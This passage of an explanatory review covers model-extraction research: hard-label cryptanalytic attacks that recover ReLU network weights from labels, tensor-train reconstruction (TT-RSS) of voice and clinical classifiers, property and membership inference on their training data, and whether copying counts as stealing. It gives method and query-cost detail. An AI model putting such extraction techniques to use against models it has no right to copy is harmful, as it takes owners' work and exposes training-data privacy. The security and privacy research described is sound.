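With three inputs, the decision boundary is like a sheet of paper folded along straight creases. All the creases made by one first-layer neuron lie in a single plane, the neuron's switching surface, and two that aren't parallel are enough to determine it. Creases made by different neurons normally don't share a plane, so the copier can also tell whether two creases belong together. With d inputs, a crease has d − 2 dimensions and the switching surface has d − 1, but the reasoning is the same. For later layers, the copier first expresses the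 creases in terms of the outputs of the layers already recovered, as in the example with u and v.

To collect a crease, the copier starts with two random inputs that get different labels and bisects to a point on the boundary. A second boundary point nearby gives a direction, and the copier moves that way until the boundary turns. It then measures the angle of the boundary on both sides of the bend, which takes a separate bisection for every input variable. In the experiments of Ito and colleagues, on networks with 784 inputs, this came to about 265,000 queries per crease.

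Chen, Dong and colleagues published the first attack of this kind at Asiacrypt 2024, in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. They reported extracting a network of 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, the attack works only on limited models and takes exponential time. Both can be true because the number of sign combinations depends on the number of neurons, not parameters. A network with 3,072 inputs needs only 33 neurons in its first layer to have 100,000 weights.

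At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and colleagues replaced the exponential search with a walk along the decision boundary. The copier starts at a bend made by the neuron in question, walks away from it in both directions, and measures the distance to the next bend made by a neuron in a later layer. The ReLU blocks the neuron's signal on the inactive side, so later neurons tend to switch sooner on the active side. Each starting point therefore counts as one vote that the side with the shorter walk is the active one. A single vote is unreliable because the walk changes other neurons too. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a confident answer takes 100 starting points in the first layer and about 1,000 in later layers.

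### How much of the 2025 attack ran on labels alone

The Eurocrypt 2025 paper's experiment on a 935,370-parameter network shows that the mathematics works on a trained classifier, but the researchers did not extract the network the way an outsider would have to. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* describes the experiment. The researchers calculated slopes from the network's real parameters to find the bends faster. Finding and combining the bends took about 16 hours on a 256-core server with graphics processors, and recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours. Those figures leave out sorting the bends by neuron. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that comparing a million points in pairs would take weeks of computation.

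The algebraic paper gives a much higher estimate, about 826,000 hours (94 years) for a full sort of 100,000 points for the first layer. Its researchers timed 18,476 comparisons and extrapolated to the number a full sort would need. That is a small sample from one implementation, and Carlini and colleagues had mentioned that many optimisations were possible, but sorting was still clearly the bottleneck.

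The walk along the boundary also used inside information. According to Ito and colleagues, the implementation for trained networks computed the boundary's angles exactly and read the neurons' states directly. An outsider must estimate both from labels. A small error in the angle can look like a bend, long steps can miss a real bend, and short steps take more queries.

Carlini and colleagues later updated their paper with an extraction that used only labels throughout. Ito and colleagues caution that the target was an artificial, untrained network with 32 inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons each. Carlini's team had chosen perpendicular weight vectors for the neurons in each hidden layer and set the biases so that every neuron was on for about half of the sampled inputs. With such weights, a copier can find points where all the earlier neurons are on, and moving from such a point towards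 the inactive side leaves later layers unchanged until an earlier neuron switches. This makes sign recovery much easier than in a trained network.

### Neurons that almost never switch

In October 2025, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* raised a more basic objection. The Eurocrypt attack needs at least two creases for every neuron, and a neuron makes a crease only where it switches. The paper argues that some neurons in deep networks switch so rarely that a copier will not find any of their creases. It calls a neuron that is almost always on "persistent" and one that is almost always off "dead". A copier can leave out a dead neuron with little harm because its output is nearly always zero, but a persistent neuron affects nearly every answer.

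If a neuron is on for a fraction p of inputs, two random inputs fall on opposite sides of its switching surface with probability 2p(1 − p). This is one half for p = 0.5 and about 0.002, or 250 times less, for p = 0.999. The researchers collected a million bends and found that the number made by each neuron in the tenth layer of their trained networks was proportional to this probability.

They trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST clothing. For each layer, they recorded the lowest probability of any neuron being on and the lowest probability of any neuron being off. Both fell roughly exponentially with depth. A copier who waits for the rarest neurons to switch would therefore need exponentially more queries as the network gets deeper.

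Leaving out even one persistent neuron causes errors in the next layer. The copier treats the missing neuron's output as zero, so the equations for every later neuron lack a term that varies. The researchers omitted one persistent neuron from the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. Using more creases reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off above zero. Wider networks had smaller errors, though a copier can't choose the width of the network being copied.

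This doesn't refute the 2025 analysis for networks whose neurons all switch reasonably often. The disagreement is over whether trained networks meet that condition. The evidence that they don't is a trend measured on random inputs in fully connected networks trained with one recipe, and nobody has proved that every deep network follows it. A directed search might also find rare switches that random sampling misses. But a neuron that never turns off has no switch to find, and the attack as Carlini and colleagues published it can't recover such a neuron.

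### Recovering a persistent neuron from the next layer

The same paper proposes a remedy called cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron's ReLU is always on and leaves its input unchanged, so the neuron passes a linear function to the next layer, and its weights are reflected in that layer's switching surfaces.

For example, let p = ReLU(2x + 3y + 10), where x and y are outputs of the previous layer that lie between 0 and 1. The sum is never below 10, so this neuron never switches. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(4p + v − 50), where v is the output of an ordinary neuron. Substituting 2x + 3y + 10 for p gives ReLU(8x + 12y + v − 10). This second neuron does switch, and from its switching surface an attacker can find the ratio of 8 to 12, which equals the persistent neuron's ratio of 2 to 3. The copy includes the persistent neuron without its ReLU, and the missing scale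 and bias become part of the next layer.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the next layer receives a mixture of them. The copier can recover the set of all possible combinations of these neurons, though not the original neurons themselves, and can replace them with any neurons that produce the same combinations. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the recovered set differed from the true one by an angle of about 10^−8.

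The copy goes wrong when a neuron the copier took to be persistent or dead changes state. If 20 neurons each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the copy is correct on at least 99.998% of inputs drawn in the same way. Someone who searches for the exceptions could still find one. The paper describes both its own attack and the 2025 attack as entirely theoretical, because they assume the copier can locate creases without numerical error.

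### Sorting the creases faster, August 2026

*Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* addresses the sorting problem. The boundary bends where one neuron switches on or off. In the cat-and-dog example, the boundary's perpendicular direction is (1, −3) while the neuron is off and (4, 0) while it is on. The difference is (3, 3), a multiple of the neuron's weights (1, 1). The copier can learn the two directions from labels but not their lengths, and so can't subtract them. But the weights must lie in the plane that the two directions span.

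Another bend made by the same neuron gives another plane that contains the same weights. In a layer with dozens or hundreds of inputs, two unrelated planes normally meet only at the origin, so two planes that share a line almost certainly come from the same neuron. This check uses four vectors, whereas the 2025 method compares about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs. A faster method estimates the weights from a single bend and groups bends whose estimates point the same way. With 2,000 points, it took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the older method.

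The researchers ran the attack using only labels on a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They recovered the signatures of the first layer in three minutes with 21 million queries. The second layer took 4.2 hours and 1.8 billion queries. They stopped in the third layer after 26 of the 64 neurons and 4.9 billion queries. The largest error in a recovered parameter was still tiny, though it grew from 2^−44 in the first layer to 2^−36 in the third.

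They also returned to the 935,370-parameter network. Sorting the creases and calculating the signatures took 6.4 hours for the first layer and 4.2 hours for the second, where it recovered 238 of 256 neurons. But they again used the real parameters to find the bends, so no one has yet extracted this network from labels alone.

Their other target was LeNet-5, a small convolutional network for recognising digits, in a version with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. A convolutional layer applies each set of weights across the whole image, so many neurons share the same weights, and the copier can combine their bends instead of having to find two from the same neuron. With 2.1 billion label queries, the attack recovered both convolutional layers in under 13 hours, and no parameter was off by more than about 10^−11. An earlier attack on the same kind of network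 used raw scores and needed 164 million queries, so in this comparison hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by about 13.

### Trained networks from labels alone, September 2026

Ito and colleagues claim to be the first to extract trained deep ReLU networks using only labels from start to finish. The group includes the three researchers who had raised the objection about persistent neurons. Its main contribution is to replace the walk along the boundary with a calculation on creases the copier has already collected.

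Like the algebraic attack, the calculation relies on the fact that the boundary's direction includes the neuron's own weights on the active side of a bend but not on the inactive side. The copier therefore checks how closely the direction on each side lines up with the signature. In the cat-and-dog example, the squared cosine of the angle between the direction and the signature (1, 1) is 0.5 on the active side and 0.2 on the inactive side. One comparison proves little, because the inactive direction may line up by chance, but the active side should stand out when the results are averaged over about 50 bends. In trained networks, the researchers also had to correct for earlier layers that stretch some directions more than others, and for neurons in the same layer with similar weights.

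The comparison used a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons. Both methods had the same 50 bends per neuron and error-free information about everything else. The new method got 506 of 510 signs right in the last four hidden layers, and a further check corrected the other four. Walking along the boundary got 337 right, including only 67 of 126 in the fifth layer, barely better than chance. That method was designed for far more than 50 bends per neuron, so the result shows how much less data the new method needs, not that the old one fails.

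A complete extraction also has to rule out false signatures, which can arise when creases made by a later neuron, or creases on the same stretch of decision boundary, happen to lie in one plane. Ito and colleagues test most of the doubtful candidates by predicting where else the candidate neuron would bend the boundary and checking whether it bends there. They also look for missing weights, like the weight on v that disappears when v is off. To recover one, the copier can move along the boundary towards a region where the earlier neuron is on. If that fails, cross-layer extraction can recover the weight from the next layer.

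The four targets had 784 inputs, 10 classes and hidden layers of only 16 neurons, which gives them about 14,000 parameters each.

| Target | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Label agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 4 hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| Digits, 6 hidden layers | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Clothing, 4 hidden layers | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
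| Clothing, 6 hidden layers | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The attack did not recover the other four hidden neurons, each of which was on for at most 1% of random inputs. After rescaling, every recovered signature was within 0.00001 of the true weights. Ito and colleagues suggest that numerical errors and the unrecovered neurons may explain the remaining disagreements. The four-layer digit network, the worst of the four, had no unrecovered neurons, so they can't explain its disagreements.

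The agreement figures come from 100,000 random inputs that look like static, not from pictures of digits or clothes. A copy with nearly exact weights ought to do well on both, but a neuron that is almost always off for static might be on for many pictures of shoes. The researchers found no persistent neurons in these networks, so they didn't test the part of the method that handles them. The networks had at most six hidden layers, so the experiments provide little evidence about the 20-layer networks behind the exponential-growth claim.

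### What this means for deployed models

All the label-based attacks described here depend on conditions that a commercial service may not meet. They assume that the copier knows the number of layers and neurons, although Shen and colleagues have shown that this isn't always necessary. They also assume that the copier can send any real numbers as inputs. An ordinary image format allows only 256 brightness levels per pixel, so a bisection on one pixel ends after eight steps, far too early to measure the angle of a boundary. Finally, the attacks assume that the target calculates with high precision, but many deployed networks use numbers of 16 bits or fewer to save time and memory. The most common 16-bit format holds about three significant digits, and rounding of that size could hide a bend or create a false one.

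The targets are also much simpler than modern commercial models. Most are fully connected ReLU networks, and the largest normally trained network that anyone has extracted from labels alone has about 14,000 parameters. Large language models have billions, and many use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their neurons have no sharp switching point. Attacks exist for some other activation functions, but nobody has shown that they work on models that large.

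Cost would stop most copiers even if the other conditions held. At Google's minimum price in 2016, 5.3 billion queries would cost about $2.7 million and 106 billion about $53 million. Sending 106 billion queries at 1,000 a second would take more than three years. Anyone who wants a digit classifier can train a better one from free data in minutes, so only someone who needs the target's exact weights would have reason to pay this much.

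Returning only labels therefore helps protect owners against parameter recovery, but that protection may not last. The sorting step, once estimated to take 94 years, took a few hours by August 2026, and a month later sign recovery no longer needed any queries of its own. Nearly all of the remaining work is in collecting the creases, which Ito and colleagues name as the next thing to improve.

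## Rebuilding a classifier as a tensor train, 2022 to 2025

Tensorization, like the cryptographic attacks, works from a network's answers, but the researchers who developed it wanted to protect privacy by discarding a network's parameters while keeping its function. *Privacy-preserving machine learning with tensor networks* (Pozas-Kerstjens, Hernández-Santana and colleagues, 2022) showed that trained weights can reveal facts about the training data that a network doesn't need for its task.

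The simplest example is a classifier with one neuron, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. The correct class depends only on the sign of x₁. The other input, x₂, is irrelevant and has the same value throughout any one training set, either +1 or −1. Training has to bring w₂x₂ + b to zero to put the boundary at x₁ = 0. Suppose w₂ starts at 0.5 and b at 0.1. If x₂ is always +1, each training step changes both numbers by the same amount, so they fall until they cancel, at 0.2 and −0.2. If x₂ is always −1, each step changes them by opposite amounts until both equal 0.3. Anyone who can see the parameters can work out which value x₂ had by checking whether w₂ and b have the same sign.

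In practice, an owner would remove a feature that never varied, so Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues also tested one that was unbalanced. They trained deep networks on records of COVID-19 cases to predict the outcome of an infection from symptoms and demographic details. They also included an input with no bearing on the outcome, which was whether the record's date was odd or even. They then trained a logistic regression on the parameters of many such networks, and it predicted well whether odd or even dates had been more common in a network's training data. They concede that it is unrealistic for an attacker to have so many labelled networks to learn from.

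The usual protection is to add noise during training, which tends to reduce accuracy. Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues proposed replacing the trained parameters with a standard set that depends only on the function the model computes. Someone who reads the standard set learns nothing that queries couldn't reveal. Defining such a set requires knowing every way to change the parameters without changing the function. Physicists already knew this for tensor trains, which they call matrix product states and use to describe systems of many quantum particles. A later review, *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models* (2026), also contrasts this method with adding noise and attributes the protection to the structure of the model.

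### Tensor trains

A tensor train computes a function of many variables by multiplying matrices. Each variable has a core, which contains one matrix for each value the variable can take. To evaluate the function, one picks the matrix for each variable's value and multiplies them in order:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = G₁(x₁) · G₂(x₂) · … · Gₙ(xₙ)

The first core contains single rows and the last contains single columns, so the product is one number. The ranks are the sizes of the matrices where neighbouring cores meet. For example, the majority vote of three bits is 1 when at least two of the bits are 1. It has a tensor train in which both ranks are 2:

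| Bit | Matrix if the bit is 0 | Matrix if the bit is 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ | row (0, 1) | row (1, 1) |
| x₂ | rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| x₃ | column (1, 0) | column (0, 1) |

For the input (1, 0, 1), the row (1, 1) times the matrix for x₂ = 0 gives (0, 1). Multiplying that by the column (0, 1) gives 1, which is correct because two of the three bits are 1.

Many other cores compute the same vote. Doubling every number in the first core and halving every number in the second doesn't change the product. More generally, the product stays the same if one multiplies the matrices of one core on the right by any invertible matrix and those of the next core on the left by its inverse, because the two cancel. Physicists call this gauge freedom. According to Pozas-Kerstjens and colleagues, it covers every way of changing the cores without changing the function. They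 used this to define a canonical form, which is one standard choice of cores for each function.

The smallest possible rank depends on the function. To find it, split the variables into a beginning and an ending and write the function's values in a table, called an unfolding. Splitting the majority vote after the second bit gives this table:

| First two bits | x₃ = 0 | x₃ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
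| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 |

The rank is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding. Here it is 2, because row 10 repeats row 01, row 00 is zero, and rows 01 and 11 are not multiples of each other. Splitting after the first bit gives the rows (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 1), which also have rank 2. In effect, the calculation has to pass two numbers across each split.

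Low ranks make tensor trains small. For a majority vote of 31 bits, no rank is above 16, so the cores contain fewer than 16,000 numbers. A full table of the same function would have 2^31 entries, more than two billion.

### Cross interpolation

Cross interpolation builds the cores from some of the function's values. It uses certain beginnings and endings as pivots at each split, or cut. For the three-bit vote, the pivots can be the endings 01 and 11 at the first cut and the beginnings 01 and 11 at the second. Both values of the remaining bit are also pivots at each cut.

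Where the pivots meet, the answers form a small table M. At the first cut, 0 followed by 01 and 11 gives 0 and 1, while 1 followed by 01 and 11 gives 1 and 1. M therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, 0). The second cut gives the same M. The value at (1, 0, 1) then comes from four multiplications:

1. The answers for x₁ = 1 followed by the endings 01 and 11 are (1, 1). Multiplying by the inverse of M gives (0, 1).
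2. The answers with x₂ = 0 in the middle, for each first bit and each last bit, form the rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying (0, 1) by these gives (0, 1).
3. Multiplying by the inverse of M at the second cut gives (1, 0). This means that after the bits 10, the function behaves exactly as it does after the pivot 01.
4. The answers for the beginnings 01 and 11 followed by x₃ = 1 are both 1, so the result is 1·1 + 0·1 = 1.

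Combining each inverse with the core to its right produces the cores in the first table. With three bits, the method saves no queries, because it queries all eight inputs, including (1, 0, 1) itself. With 31 bits, 16 suitable beginnings and 16 suitable endings at each cut are enough. The method then needs at most 16 × 2 × 16 = 512 queries per bit, or about 16,000 in total, and the resulting tensor train is correct on all two billion inputs.

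The pivots must be chosen so that M has an inverse. The endings 01 and 10 at the first cut would not work, because the two columns of M would be identical. The older algorithm, TT-CI (tensor train via cross interpolation), starts with a guess and sweeps along the chain, looking for pivots that make the determinant of M as large as possible. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so practical versions use a greedy search.

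### TT-RSS, step by step

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues replaced this search with samples. Their algorithm is called TT-RSS, short for "Tensor Train via Recursive Sketching from Samples". Its pivots are complete inputs, such as images or voice recordings of the kind the target normally handles. It makes a single pass along the chain:

1. Recombine the pivots. For the variable in position k, take the part of one pivot before k, a test value for k, and the part of another pivot after k. With the pivots 0110 and 1011 and k = 3, the beginnings are 01 and 10, the endings are 0 and 1, and the test values are 0 and 1. Together they make eight inputs, from 0100 to 1011.
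2. Query the target on all these inputs and arrange the answers in a table, with a column for each ending. For a continuous variable such as brightness, fit a simple formula to the answers. If it is a straight line, two test values are enough. Answers of 0.2 at brightness 0 and 0.7 at brightness 1 become 0.2 + 0.5x.
3. Project the table by multiplying its columns by a random orthogonal matrix, which replaces the endings with random mixtures of them. This makes the result depend less on any particular ending.
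4. Truncate the table with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes it as a sum of simple patterns in order of strength. If the strengths are 8, 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and the copier wants 99% of their total, the first three patterns are enough. The number of patterns kept is the rank, and the copier can also set a maximum.
5. Solve for the cores. The table for position k − 1 describes what the copy has to carry forward from each beginning, and the table for position k describes the same thing one variable later. Core k contains the matrices that turn one into the other as accurately as possible, in the least-squares sense. This step needs no further queries.

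The truncation can make a TT-RSS copy differ from the target even at the pivots, where cross interpolation with nested pivots is exact. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a copy that matched the target's outputs exactly might also reproduce its overfitting.

Recombining N pivots gives at most N beginnings and N endings for each position. Trying d test values with every pair of beginning and ending takes at most N²d queries per variable, or about N²dn for n variables. The number of queries therefore grows linearly with the number of variables and quadratically with the number of pivots. The calculations after the queries take time that grows with the cube of N.

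Most of these queries are mixtures of two samples, such as the top of a handwritten 3 above the bottom of a 7. Because of these mixtures, the method can't work from data alone. A data set of a few thousand digits contains almost no images that begin like one sample and end like another, so a table built from data would be nearly empty except where both parts come from the same sample. The target model can fill in the rest because it returns an answer for any input.

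### Tests with scores

TT-RSS can recover its target exactly if the target is a tensor train of low rank. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues generated random tensor trains with rank 10. With 35 random pivots, the median error on 1,000 test inputs was below 10^−14 for both 100 and 200 binary variables, no more than rounding error. For 100 variables, reconstruction took about four seconds and, by the formula, 245,000 queries out of 2^100 possible inputs. With 20 pivots, a run could be exact or badly wrong.

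For the exact runs, they also computed the overlap between copy and target across the whole domain, and found that the two were the same function. This is functional equivalence, the goal that Jagielski and colleagues thought training could not guarantee. The check is NP-hard for ReLU networks but easy for tensor trains, because a sum over all inputs reduces to a chain of small matrix products.

TT-RSS was equally successful on the AKLT state, a textbook example from quantum physics. This state of a chain of interacting particles has a tensor train of rank 2. TT-RSS reproduced it exactly from 12 pivots for chains of up to 500 particles, and six pivots were enough to identify its phase of matter. Reading such properties from the cores is one of the legitimate uses Pareja Monturiol and colleagues have in mind.

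Neural networks are harder because nothing guarantees that their ranks are low. The researchers trained networks with hidden layers of 500 and 200 neurons on two sets of small images. One contained black-and-white patterns of vertical bars or horizontal stripes, and the other was MNIST, shrunk to 12 by 12 pixels. TT-RSS built copies of rank 10 from the networks' class probabilities. The table gives the median share, over ten runs, of test images that the copy and the target classified differently.

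| Target | TT-RSS, 50 pivots | TT-RSS, 100 pivots | TT-CI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bars and stripes, 12 × 12 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Bars and stripes, 16 × 16 | 1.2% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Bars and stripes, 20 × 20 | 13.7% | 15.1% | 3.9% |
| MNIST, 12 × 12 | 31.2% | 20.7% | 84.1% |

These figures measure fidelity, so a difference of 20.7% means 79.3% agreement. Two models that guessed independently among ten digits would differ 90% of the time, so the TT-CI copy of the digit classifier is almost worthless. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suspect that its outputs were close to zero on every test image. The function being copied is nearly flat except for some narrow peaks, which the search for pivots apparently missed. TT-RSS starts from real digits, so it doesn't have to find the peaks. TT-CI was the more faithful method on the largest bars-and-stripes images, where the search did work.

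Even so, 79.3% agreement is poor for digits. With 100 pivots, two test values and 144 pixels, the formula gives about 2.9 million queries, each answered with scores. The method Papernot and colleagues presented in 2017 could work with 6,400 labels, and Correia-Silva and colleagues found its digit copies a little over 80% accurate. Agreement and accuracy are roughly comparable here because the target was 98% accurate.

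Part of the difficulty is that a tensor train is a chain, whereas an image is a grid. In a 12 by 12 image read row by row, a pixel and the one below it are 12 places apart, so the cores between them have to carry information about both. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues mention that a tensor train trained directly on the digits can get close to 98% accuracy. The format can therefore represent a good digit classifier, though not necessarily one that makes the same mistakes as the network.

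### A voice classifier that returns only labels

In their main privacy experiment, Pareja Monturiol and colleagues used only the target's labels. They say that an ordinary user has the same access, and that tensorization with it can be considered a form of model-stealing attack.

The targets classified voices as female or male. The recordings came from CommonVoice, a public collection, and the researchers reduced one second of each to 500 numbers describing its frequencies. They trained 3,250 networks, each with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, on data sets in which the share of speakers with an English accent, rather than a Canadian one, ranged from 1% to 99%. On average, the networks were about 82% accurate on 300 test recordings, divided equally by gender and accent.

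For tensorization, they treated each network as a function that returns 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the other. They used 100 pivots, two test values per variable and a maximum rank of 5. The pivots came from speakers who weren't in the network's training data but had the same mix of accents. The tensor trains were typically 70% to 75% accurate. After ten rounds of further training on a small data set, their accuracy rose to between 78% and 80%.

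Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the copies performed much of the task before any further training. A larger copy would not necessarily have done better. In a separate test on similar voice classifiers, with 50 runs for each setting, more pivots gave higher and steadier accuracy, but raising the maximum rank or using more elaborate formulas lowered it. This is probably because small errors in each core multiply along a chain of 500 cores.

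The voice test is incomplete evidence of extraction because it reports task accuracy but not fidelity to the original network. A network that is 82% accurate and a copy that is 75% accurate could agree on 57% to 93% of recordings, depending on how many errors they share. For a retrained copy with 80% accuracy, the range is 62% to 98%. Because these ranges overlap, agreement could have fallen while accuracy rose.

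The further training used about 200 recordings, including the pivots. CommonVoice gives each speaker's gender, but Pareja Monturiol and colleagues don't specify whether they trained on these true labels or on the network's answers. If they used the true labels, the improvement came from the data and is no evidence of copying; if they used the network's answers, it came from ordinary copy training. Either way, the improvement didn't come from tensorization, so 70% to 75% is the figure to judge the method by.

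A good control would be a tensor train trained from a random start on the same 200 recordings. The paper comes closest to this when it compares starting points for training tensor trains on this task. Starting from a tensorized network gave the highest and most stable training accuracy, but not always the best test accuracy, so some of its advantage may disappear on new voices.

### The cost for a copier

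With 100 pivots, two test values and 500 inputs, N²dn comes to ten million queries for one voice classifier. The real number is higher if the researchers used more than two test values for each variable. At Google's minimum price in 2016, ten million queries would cost $5,000. The network has about 25,000 parameters, so the copy needs roughly 400 labels per parameter. The copy's cores contain almost as many numbers as the network has parameters, so it saves almost no space.

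Recovering a network's weights from labels takes far more queries. Ito and colleagues needed 5.3 billion for a network of about 14,000 parameters, but they also recovered nearly every weight and reached at least 98% label agreement. Training a copy can take far fewer queries. In tests by Oliynyk and colleagues, 10,000 labels for real photographs gave 85% to 91% agreement on a ten-class problem. Nobody has reported a direct comparison of a trained copy and a tensor train with the same target and number of queries, and the targets in these studies differ too much for their results to serve as one. Still, someone who only wanted a copy that predicts well would have little reason to choose tensorization.

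The number of queries also grows with the size of the input. With the same number of pivots and test values, a classifier for 32 by 32 colour images, which has 3,072 inputs, would take 61 million queries to rebuild, and one for 224 by 224 colour images would take about three billion.

Nearly all of these inputs would be unlike the target's usual inputs. With 100 pivots, there are 10,000 ways to pair a beginning with an ending, and only 100 of them take both from the same recording. Near either end of the chain, a mixture is almost entirely one recording, but in the middle it combines the low frequencies of one speaker with the high frequencies of another. The target's labels for these mixtures still describe its function, as labels for unrelated photographs did in the 2018 experiments. But if the owner had set the target to give false answers when its confidence was low, as Shafran and colleagues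 did, the damage to a tensorized copy would probably be severe. An owner who monitored traffic might also notice millions of queries assembled from the same 100 recordings.

The test also assumes the copier can submit the 500 numbers directly. A real voice service would more likely accept audio and compute the frequencies itself, so the copier would first have to create sounds that produced the right numbers.

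The method needs few real samples, which helps the copier. One hundred recordings from the right population were enough here, and the copier didn't need their labels to choose the queries. Those samples still represent prior knowledge of what the target does. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues suggest that someone without any could search for inputs to which the model assigns a high probability, but they didn't test this on a neural network. The search would be harder if the service returned only labels, without probabilities to guide it.

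How much the low fidelity matters depends on what the copy is for. When Pareja Monturiol and colleagues compare TT-RSS with TT-CI, they say they aim for a good approximation of the distribution behind the data, even if the result differs considerably from the network. Elsewhere in the same paper, they say the goal is to preserve the form of the network's own approximation. The looser aim is enough for an owner who wants a private model that works, but not for someone who wants the copy to repeat the target's mistakes.

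### What the cores reveal about the training data

The privacy experiment tested whether an attacker could tell which accent had been more common in a voice classifier's training data. For each degree of imbalance, the researchers trained a logistic regression on hundreds of classifiers to carry out the attack. One version used the classifiers' parameters, and the other used the labels they gave to 100 recordings.

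With the original networks, the attack on parameters was nearly 100% accurate at every imbalance, even when the accents were split 40 to 60. Tensorization alone reduced the attack's accuracy. Attacks on the cores became more accurate as the imbalance grew, and did about as well as attacks on the tensor trains' labels. This is expected, because TT-RSS built the cores from labels without using the network's parameters.

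The researchers then used the gauge freedom to scramble the cores, multiplying neighbouring cores by random orthogonal matrices and their inverses. This left every answer unchanged, but attacks on the scrambled cores were 50% accurate, the same as chance. The researchers preferred scrambling to the canonical form of 2022 because the function determines the canonical cores, so any trace of the accent in the function also appears in them.

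The 50% applies only to an attacker who feeds the scrambled numbers directly into a logistic regression. Anyone who holds the cores can still run the model on 100 recordings, and the attack on labels works exactly as well after scrambling as before. An attacker could also convert the scrambled cores back into canonical form. Scrambling therefore hides information in the parameters that doesn't affect the model's outputs, but the outputs still reveal something about the accents. The attack on labels did worse against tensor trains than against the original networks. Pareja Monturiol and colleagues think this may be because the low rank limits how much a copy can memorise, which would also explain some of the copy's lost accuracy.

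### A follow-up on clinical models

*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot et al., 2026) applied TT-RSS to models that predict whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. The models were logistic regressions with 22 parameters and small neural networks with 818. The researchers rounded each model's outputs to 2, 6 or 10 levels before tensorizing it, so with two levels TT-RSS received only labels.

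The copies lost little accuracy. On 515 patients from outside the training set, median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for responders and non-responders) fell from 69% to 66% for the logistic regressions and from 69% to 67% for the networks when TT-RSS had only labels. Occasionally, a copy was no better than chance. The researchers attribute this to the method's randomness and reported medians because of it. As in the voice test, they didn't measure how often copy and target agreed.

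Tensorization is a very inefficient way to copy a logistic regression. With 50 pivots and 21 inputs, the formula gives about 105,000 queries, whereas equation solving needs 22 if the service returns precise scores. The same paper demonstrates equation solving on LORIS, a logistic regression publicly available on a US government website. LORIS returns rounded scores, so the researchers could recover its coefficients only approximately. That was enough for a further attack to identify the group of patients on whom LORIS had been trained, with a score of 0.99 out of 1. The attack also gave a high score, 0.81, to the group that the developers had set aside for testing, which came from the same original data set.

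The researchers then measured how well an attacker could tell which of six groups of patients were in a model's training data. The table gives the share of correct guesses, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model | From labels | From scores | From parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Its tensor train, built from labels | 67% | 82% | 51% |
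| Neural network | 74% | 86% | 63% |
| Its tensor train, built from labels | 58% | 62% | 51% |

The 51% in the second row applies only to an attacker who reads the scrambled cores directly. An attacker who knows that the tensor train imitates a logistic regression can evaluate it, estimate the original coefficients and attack those instead, which raises the figure to 75%. The researchers give no formal guarantee about what the model's answers reveal, and describe their protection there as empirical, based on the attacks they tried.

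They also say that one could tensorize an existing clinical model without access to the original patient data, but in their own experiments they drew all the pivots from the training set.

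## Whether copying through ordinary access is stealing, the dispute to 2026

Pareja Monturiol and colleagues developed tensorization mainly to let owners replace a network with a copy that reveals less about its training data. But in the one-sentence Remark 4.1, they write that tensorizing a model with only black-box access "can be considered a form of model-stealing attack", because it reconstructs the model with no more than a user's access. They cite Tramèr and colleagues in support.

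Just before the remark, they note that a provider running the algorithm can use its own model's class probabilities, while a user may have only the labels. In the voice experiment they took the user's position, although they had trained the networks and could have read every weight. Taken literally, the remark implies that they stole their own models. Nobody would accept that, so whether copying is stealing must depend on something besides access.

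### Two definitions of model stealing

Tramèr and colleagues define stealing a model as duplicating its functionality through black-box access, with no prior knowledge of its parameters or training data. This definition does not require the owner to have objected or lost anything. Oliynyk and colleagues add the condition that the copier obtains the model's properties or behaviour to the detriment of the lawful owner.

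Harming the owner is different from acting without permission. A student who copies a free classifier for a class exercise, against its terms, and then deletes the copy does the owner no measurable harm. A researcher the owner invites to test a service may publish a weakness that drives customers away. If harm decided what counts as stealing, the researcher would be the thief rather than the student.

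Oliynyk and colleagues also write that a model is intellectual property, and that someone who steals its behaviour takes that property. This assumes that behaviour is property, which is the point in dispute, since competitors are free to imitate much of what a product does.

The field's vocabulary doesn't settle the question either, because it doesn't show whether anyone broke an agreement. Oliynyk and colleagues list other names for the same kind of attack, including "reverse-engineering", "copy", "mimicking" and "model approximation". The target can be a "victim" or a "mentor", and the copy a "stolen model" or a "student". *Knockoff Nets* mixes the language of theft and teaching. It trains the knockoff on a victim's answers to a "transfer set", the term Hinton and colleagues had used for the inputs in ordinary distillation.

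### Applying the definitions to tensorization

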